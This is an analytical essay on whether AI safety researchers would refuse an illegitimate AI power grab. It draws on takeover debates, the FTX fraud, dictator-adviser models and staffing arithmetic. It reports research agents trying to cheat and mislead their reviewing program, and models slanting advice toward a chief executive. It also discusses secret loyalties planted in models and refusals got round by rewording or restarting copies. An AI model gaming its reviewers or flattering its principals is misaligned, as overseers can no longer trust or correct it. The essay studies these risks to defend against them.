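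In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He argued that developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. Anyone who seized the world would also probably be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, and might be vengeful or sadistic. He admitted that if an AI seized power, some of its training must have failed, and that developers might train future systems mostly to complete tasks, with less attention to kindness.

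The comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the LessWrong version of the note, show that safety-minded people are divided on the question. One commenter called it a blind spot for the forum. Another, who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, replied that several people there had discussed it and concluded that human takeover was probably better. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Davidson only if alignment is easy. If it is harder, he thought, an AI would be both more likely to take over and more likely to have bad values.

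Others disagreed about extinction. One argued that hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, while a misaligned AI could easily kill everyone in pursuit of some other goal. The same person argued that a dictatorship leaves a chance of recovery. The reply was that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, and that a dictator who could replace his subjects with machines might kill nearly all of them.

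Hubinger's point implies that the harder someone thinks alignment is, the better human rule looks by comparison, but the more they should doubt that plotters could control their AI. So for a very worried person to find joining a coup attractive, they would also have to believe that this particular project was unusually good at alignment, perhaps because of their own work on it. Safety researchers are more susceptible to that belief than anyone else.

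### Does the AI safety community seek power?

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued more generally that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", by which he meant that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, shaping the values of AI systems, giving jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk, and keeping research and models secret.

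Ngo thought that the AI safety community sought power more than most other advocacy groups, and offered three explanations. Its members tend to judge actions by their consequences, and gaining power is an obvious way to bring about the consequences they want. They feel urgency, and many expect the rest of the world to act too late. They also concentrate on recruiting elites with similar motives. Ngo warned that outsiders cannot easily tell good motives from bad ones and will resist anyone who seems to be gathering power, though he wasn't accusing the community of selfishness. He advised people to work on legitimacy and to drop the idea that it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that idea would tempt them to control everybody else.

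Readers raised several objections to Ngo's claim. Some doubted the comparison with other movements, since Ngo had measured nothing and environmental groups also want to reorganise society. Another thought the term "power-seeking" was loaded, because it could make someone sound sinister for networking to get a job in housing policy. Critics also pointed out that Ngo's own employer was trying to build the most powerful technology in history, and that some of the behaviour he described was an attempt to restrain it. A later reviewer gave the post no credit because they thought AI safety would become a partisan issue in the US as it grew more prominent, however cooperative its advocates were.

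The most relevant dispute concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Its researchers had discussed using a controllable AI for a single action that would stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Their example, which they said would not work in practice, was melting all the world's advanced computer chips. Critics called this close to a plan for taking over the world, because private citizens who tried it would start with something like terrorism and end up fighting their own government. Defenders replied that MIRI had described what somebody with such an AI might do, had not said that MIRI itself would do it, and had no wish to replace governments.

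Whoever was right about MIRI, a private group that secretly built an AI to destroy other people's computers would be running an illegitimate AI project. Its founders would almost certainly be safety-minded, since nobody else would have the motive, and the project would probably have enough safety specialists.

Ngo's claim is better evidence that concern about AI safety tempts people to join an illegitimate project than that it leads them to join one. Raising money and lobbying are lawful, and many people who do both would refuse to break the law. Ngo later joined the former OpenAI employees who asked a court to hear their case for keeping the nonprofit in control.

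### FTX and Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto companies are a real case of people with shared altruistic aims facing an illegitimate project. He founded Alameda Research, a trading firm, in 2017, and many of its early staff were effective altruists who planned to give away much of what they earned. Effective altruism overlaps heavily with AI safety, and Bankman-Fried's foundation later paid for AI safety work.

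In April 2018 Tara Mac Aulay, a cofounder of Alameda who had previously run the Centre for Effective Altruism, left with a group of colleagues. She later wrote that they left partly because of concerns about risk management and business ethics. Michael Lewis reports in *Going Infinite* (2023) that the entire management team and about half the staff quit. According to TIME's reporting in 2023, some of them warned prominent effective altruists about Bankman-Fried, but the movement kept accepting his money.

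Caroline Ellison had joined Alameda only weeks before and stayed. Bankman-Fried opened the exchange FTX in 2019, and Alameda secretly spent FTX customers' deposits. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ellison, who had become head of Alameda, pleaded guilty and testified against him, as did two senior FTX engineers, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh.

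The testimony shows how altruistic reasoning can contribute to fraud. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit his aim of doing the most good. She said that working with him made her more willing to lie and steal. Singh, also an effective altruist, testified that he learned the size of the shortfall in September 2022 and considered leaving, but feared that his departure would bring the company down. This argument for staying inside led him further into the fraud.

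Other people with the same ideals quit as soon as they knew. Christian Drappi, a software engineer at Alameda, resigned soon after Ellison told staff what had happened. The team running FTX's charitable Future Fund, which then included Aschenbrenner, resigned within days of the collapse. By then the project had failed, so they gave up much less by leaving than Singh would have two months earlier.

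The people who walked out in 2018 objected to carelessness and dishonesty at a small firm. FTX did not yet exist, so they had not refused to steal from its customers. Their departure left Bankman-Fried with the colleagues who trusted him most. The people who left and those who took part therefore probably differed less in how much good they wanted to do than in how they judged their leader, how gradually they became involved and what they thought could justify breaking a rule.

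FTX is only an analogy, since it was a trading firm rather than an AI project, and concern for the poor or for animals differs from fear of misaligned AI. Nobody knows whether effective altruists joined the fraud more readily than ordinary traders would have. Many effective altruists condemned it, and some had long argued that good ends don't justify breaking ordinary moral rules. But the case shows that a strong moral mission doesn't reliably keep people from joining in wrongdoing.

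### People who fear both kinds of takeover

The best reply to all this is that many safety researchers regard concentrated power as a catastrophe in its own right, and the work on AI-enabled coups comes largely from their circles. Before he joined Forethought, Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might transform the world, according to 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*. AXRP introduces him as a researcher on the speed of AI progress who later turned to coups. In his note on human takeover, he thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI over safety concerns, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception.

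Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI, also treats the two dangers separately. In *Buck's Shortform*, he objects to the term "AI misuse" because it lumps together weak groups that gain the means to do great harm and powerful people who gain far more power over everyone else. One of his examples of the latter is a government leader who uses AI to stage a coup and set up a permanent totalitarian regime.

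Many precautions would work against both threats. In his LessWrong reply, Davidson listed audits of models for hidden aims, protection against tampering, clear rules for AI in government and the military, and openness about what AI systems can do. A researcher who builds such checks is well placed to notice when a leader tries to get round them. This makes it more plausible that safety-minded people would recognise an illegitimate project.

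However, the people who write about coups are a self-selected group. Other safety-minded people argue that worrying about who controls AI is itself dangerous because it drives companies to race each other, and that developers should clearly prioritise preventing extinction over that concern. A researcher who holds this view could still detest a coup, but she would find it harder to refuse to take part if the organisers persuaded her that the alternative was extinction.

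### Which way the worry pushes

Concern about AI safety most likely leads some researchers to refuse and others to join. It should make them more likely to refuse a project that is both illegitimate and reckless, because they have two reasons to object. It could make them less likely to refuse if the organisers appear careful and can point to a worse rival, since only people worried about rogue AI would accept a bad ruler as protection against it. In cases between these, their choice depends on whether they believe the rival is real, whether they expect to have any influence inside the project, how bad they think human rule would be, and whether they keep to rules such as Saunders's even when they calculate that an exception would be better.

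A plotter could exploit this by recruiting safety staff with a story about a reckless competitor and saying little about who would hold power afterwards. The survey experiment proposed earlier could test this tactic. Half of the people who read about the careful illegitimate project would also read that a less careful rival was about to finish first. If the warning lowered refusal more among safety-minded people than among their colleagues, the organisers of a real project could use it to recruit the people thought likeliest to refuse.

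An average could hide such a split. Suppose half of the safety-minded staff would refuse an illegitimate project 60% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, while 35% of everyone else would refuse. Safety-minded staff would then refuse at the same overall rate as everyone else, but someone who could tell the two halves apart could recruit nine in ten of the more willing half.

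## What would an illegitimate project lose if objectors stayed out?

Before anyone refuses, the organisers of an illegitimate project can use loyalty screening, which means choosing or keeping staff for their expected obedience and accepting some loss of skill. The project's losses then depend on whom the organisers turn away as well as on who refuses, and on whether anyone else can do the missing people's work.

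### Why a threatened ruler picks the less able adviser

*Dictators and Their Viziers*, a 2011 paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, studies this choice in dictatorships. The political scientist Gehlbach credits them with the first model of the tradeoff between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a ruler chooses an adviser, or vizier, and knows how able each candidate is. An enemy may later try to buy the adviser's help in overthrowing the ruler. An able adviser can tell whether the enemy is strong enough to succeed, but a less able one cannot.

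To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose loyal service is worth 1 to the adviser, joining a successful plot is worth 3, and joining a failed one is worth −5, because the ruler will have him killed. Half of the ruler's enemies are strong enough to succeed. The able adviser can tell which these are and joins only them. The less able adviser has to guess, and joining is worth −1 to him on average, so he stays loyal. He would do better by joining only if more than three-quarters of enemies were that strong.

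Now suppose that staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler, and that an able adviser's good advice raises this to 110. If there is a 5% chance that a strong enemy will turn up, the able adviser is the better choice, because 95% of 110 is 104.5, which is more than 100. If the chance is 20%, he is worth only 88, and the ruler should pick the mediocre one. The able adviser stops being the better choice at about 9%.

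One of the two economists called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin let the ruler repress his opponents. Repression reduces the threat to him but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he cares even more about loyalty. They wanted to explain disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop the decision.

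The leader of an illegitimate AI project would also have a lot to lose, probably including his freedom. For him, the dangerous skill is finding out what an AI system will really do, because a researcher with that skill might discover a hidden loyalty. He also needs that skill to keep the system under control. In the vizier model, the vizier betrays his master only for gain. If we add conscience to the model, the leader has a reason to avoid principled people as well as able ones.

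### Loyalty and skill in the Chinese army

In *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) tested part of this idea on more than 10,000 appointments in China's army. He treated a past career connection to a top party leader as a sign of loyalty, and combat experience as one sign of professional skill. The share of generals on the party's Central Committee with a connection to a top leader rose from 21% to 39% around the protests and party splits of 1987 and 1989 and the Bo Xilai affair of 2012, a crisis within the party elite. The share with combat experience rose from 6% to 23% when military incidents around Taiwan raised tensions with the United States from the late 1990s.

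Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results from Mattingly's data, but the size and statistical significance of the results for foreign threats varied when they analysed the data in other ways. The evidence supports the prediction that leaders who fear rivals at home promote people they trust. It doesn't test the explanation about who can recognise a strong plotter or show that the army became worse at fighting. Mattingly also found that leaders in ordinary times looked for both loyalty and skill.

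An AI project could face both kinds of threat at once. Fear of exposure would push its leader towards loyal staff, and fear that a competitor will finish first towards skilled staff. Mattingly's theory doesn't predict the leader's choice in that case, which Mattingly says depends on which threat the leader thinks matters more. A plotter inside the leading company, with no close competitor, would be freest to choose loyal staff.

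Other research suggests that a leader can sometimes have both loyalty and competence. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* offers a different explanation for why dictators fear competent armies, according to a summary at Political Science Now. Such armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the ruler. Safety researchers whom rival companies would gladly hire are in a similar position. *Loyalty and Competence*, a test on public agencies, found highly competent officials where careers were long and private-sector contacts were few, and also where the agencies were powerful enough for their loyalty to matter. A secret national AI project that kept its researchers for decades, away from the companies that might hire them, could therefore be better able to keep its skill than a company plot.

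### Refusing, being turned away and never being asked

People may be missing from a project because they refused, because recruiters turned them away, or because nobody asked them, and the results can differ. In the invented company of 1,000 people, 30% of the 100 safety-minded employees and 6% of the others object. If all the objectors leave, the safety-minded fall from 10% of the staff to 7.6% (70 of 916).

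Suppose instead that recruiters consider the same 1,000 people. They turn away 80% of the safety-minded, because they expect trouble from them, and 20% of everyone else. That leaves 20 safety-minded people out of 740, or 2.7%. Refusal alone would bring the share that low only if more than three-quarters of the safety-minded objected while everyone else objected at the same 6%. Recruiters' suspicion can therefore change a project's staff more than refusal does, even if the suspicion is mostly mistaken.

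A covert project may need only a small team, which can easily have no safety-minded members. The last column below assumes the organisers pick 20 people at random from those who are left.

| Who is left | Staff | Safety-minded | Share | Chance that a team of 20 has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 12% |
| Everyone except objectors | 916 | 70 | 7.6% | 20% |
| Those the recruiters accept | 740 | 20 | 2.7% | 57% |

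Organisers who pick people they already know may never ask a safety-minded person, even if they didn't set out to avoid them. The team's makeup then depends on who the leader's friends are, so outsiders can't estimate it from a company's staff list.

This kind of screening is also a clumsy way to remove objectors. If recruiters can't tell which individuals would object, turning away those 260 people removes only about 35 of the company's 84 objectors. About 49 objectors remain among the other 740 people, and 43 of those objectors aren't safety-minded. An organiser who understood this would look at people's past actions, such as signing a protest letter under their own name, rather than their views on AI risk. The army officials who sorted the signatories of Szilard's petition into lists in 1945 may have reasoned similarly.

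Screening excludes more people when more of them are safety-minded. If 600 of the 1,000 were safety-minded, the same recruiters would turn away 560 people, and 27% of the remaining workforce would still be safety-minded. A plotter at such a company might find it easier to deceive the staff than to replace them.

### Who else could do the safety work

A fall in the number of safety-minded people isn't enough to support the argument, because people who don't worry about catastrophe can do much of the work that keeps an AI system under control. An engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly may still be very good at finding out why a model doesn't follow its instructions.

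How much skill a project loses depends on how many of the people skilled in AI safety are also safety-minded. Suppose 40 people at the invented company have real skill in AI safety, and 30 of them are safety-minded. If they object at the same rates as their colleagues, about 30 of the 40 remain after the objectors leave, but the recruiters would accept only 14. If just half of the 40 were safety-minded, the recruiters would accept 20. No published survey gives the actual overlap at any company, and the overlap matters more for a project that screens its staff than for one that doesn't.

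A leader who wants obedient AI has a strong reason to pay for this work. High salaries could attract good engineers, especially if they believed the purpose was lawful. But he can only pay people to fix problems he knows about, and he may not know that his system is misaligned. Subordinates who depend on his favour have a reason not to tell him about their doubts if he is proud of the system.

A leader can also protect himself by keeping staff ignorant. In the viziers model, an able adviser is dangerous because of what he knows, so a ruler who could keep the important facts from him wouldn't need a mediocre adviser instead. The organisers of an AI project could tell their safety team that the project was a defensive system for the government. Nobody would object, and the project would keep the team's skills. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge helped make the atomic bomb without knowing what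 they were working on.

Competent testers who don't know about the plot might find a hidden loyalty and report it as a fault. If the organisers gave them a version without it, nobody skilled would have checked the system that will be used. So uninformed staff can solve many of the ordinary problems, such as a model that ignores instructions or invents facts, but they are much less useful for checking whether the secret part of the system works as the organisers intend.

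### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems may soon do some of this work. In August 2026 Anthropic released a study of the idea, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, and asked them to fix ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking.

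Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests of the fault. The agents could see each other's results and keep trying for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

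The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety up to eight hours to propose methods. These people covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on each of these, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

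Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts on each fault, so luck inflates it. Still, the agents were cheap to run. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, while eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200.

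In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65% of a perfect score on a set of automated safety conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full process.

This is evidence that losing human safety staff may matter less to an illegitimate project than it used to. A company with its own advanced model could do a lot of routine alignment work with a handful of engineers. But people had made most of the important decisions before the agents started. They chose the ten faults, checked that the tests measured them and kept the hidden tests out of the agents' reach. They also wrote rules against cheating and had reason to want those rules to work.

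Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their reasoning, but warned that later models might not. A plotter who relied on such agents would need somebody to keep checking that they still revealed their cheating.

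### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought sees automation mainly as a threat to the check that human staff provide. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI workers, even if they never mean to seize power. In one example, a leading company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management persuades people that these would hurt productivity. The system will later carry out unethical but legal instructions, which could include putting a secret loyalty into the next model.

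As with Project Prometheus, the people who would have refused are gone before anyone has an illegitimate purpose, so no recruiter had to screen them out. They lost the dull dispute about what an AI worker should refuse to do, which was their best chance of affecting the outcome.

Automation might also free leaders from the viziers' tradeoff between loyalty and skill. *Loyal Agents*, a paper from September 2026, describes training AI agents to protect the interests of the person they work for when they deal with others who may exploit them. The training did not lower the agents' scores on mathematical reasoning or on understanding stories, and more training in those skills did not make the agents more loyal. If this holds for stronger systems, a leader could have loyalty and skill in the same worker, which a threatened ruler in the model couldn't. But protecting an employer's interests in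 dealings with others is very different from obeying him in a coup.

Loyal AI may also share loyal people's tendency to slant advice towards what their boss wants. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested whether leading models shift their advice to suit a chief executive they report to. In one trial, a model calculated in its working how a decision would affect a bonus, but its explanation emphasised the risk of poor execution and the short-term returns. Several models showed no significant resistance to the bias, and changing the order of the documents made no detectable difference. An explicit instruction worked better than a general reminder to be objective, though the researchers could not establish that it removed the bias. A plotter who had dismissed every human objector might be left with an AI adviser that told him what he wanted to hear about his own AI.

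Anthropic's alignment researchers also found that teams of AI agents working towards a shared goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Testing each agent separately might therefore miss some of the danger in a workforce of AI agents.

### Who notices, and who can stop

The strongest reason to expect a project with fewer safety-minded people to be more dangerous is that such people are more likely to notice faults nobody has defined yet. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models. Their agents need a score to improve, which these failures lack. Someone who expects an AI system to deceive her is more likely to distrust an odd result that has passed all the standard tests, and to spend a week investigating it without being asked.

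People who fear AI can still miss problems. Anthropic employs many of them, yet after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It then added new tests, including one that gives a model a task with no permitted solution. An illegitimate project could make the same mistake and learn from it more slowly, since it could not publish what happened or ask outsiders to investigate.

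Noticing a danger also does little good unless someone can stop the work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the scoring program scored only methods the monitor had approved, so the system could block a bad proposal. But people chose that rule, and whoever owns such a system can switch it off. At OpenAI the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers, as William Saunders complained, and the leader of a secret project would answer to even fewer people.

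Losing objectors adds less to the risk if the project's leader would have ignored their warnings anyway. Little changes inside the project, but there is less chance that someone will tell outsiders about it. A project whose leader fears failure and does listen loses much more, because he has driven away the people most likely to bring him bad news.

### Could AI take the objector's place?

Forethought recommends training AI systems to do some of the refusing, by following the law and declining to help anyone get around a project's security or insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that companies log and review what people ask their AI to do, and protect their security systems from their own senior executives.

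Unlike a human objector, such an AI would have no salary or unsold shares to lose, and a company could put it in every team, including those no safety researcher would join. But writing rules for it is hard, because a coup may begin with lobbying or a search for weaknesses in software, both of which have honest uses, and a clever leader could use AI to draft a legal justification for each step. Rules that are too cautious would slow everyone's work and give a leader a good excuse to remove them.

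Copies of one AI are also much less varied than people. In the Amsterdam experiment on obedience, 9% of students reported the unethical study. If 20 people each independently had a 9% chance of reporting a project, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of them did. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figure might be lower. But 20 copies of the same model would tend to make the same decision. If the model's training left only a 9% chance that it would report this kind of project, adding 19 more copies would hardly raise the chance of a report.

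When a leader asks a person to do something wrong and the person refuses, that person becomes a potential witness. If an AI refuses, the leader can reword the request, start again with a copy that has no record of the first attempt, or try a different model. Someone other than the leader therefore has to read the logs. Company employees can already use versions of models with few safety limits, and an executive might demand the same for himself.

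Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. It argues that they become harder to remove once they are well established and do little harm to productivity, and that other powerful people may resist. A government, for instance, can't change the terms of a contract with an AI company on its own. But people have to design the protections, check them and defend them in meetings before anyone tries to seize power.
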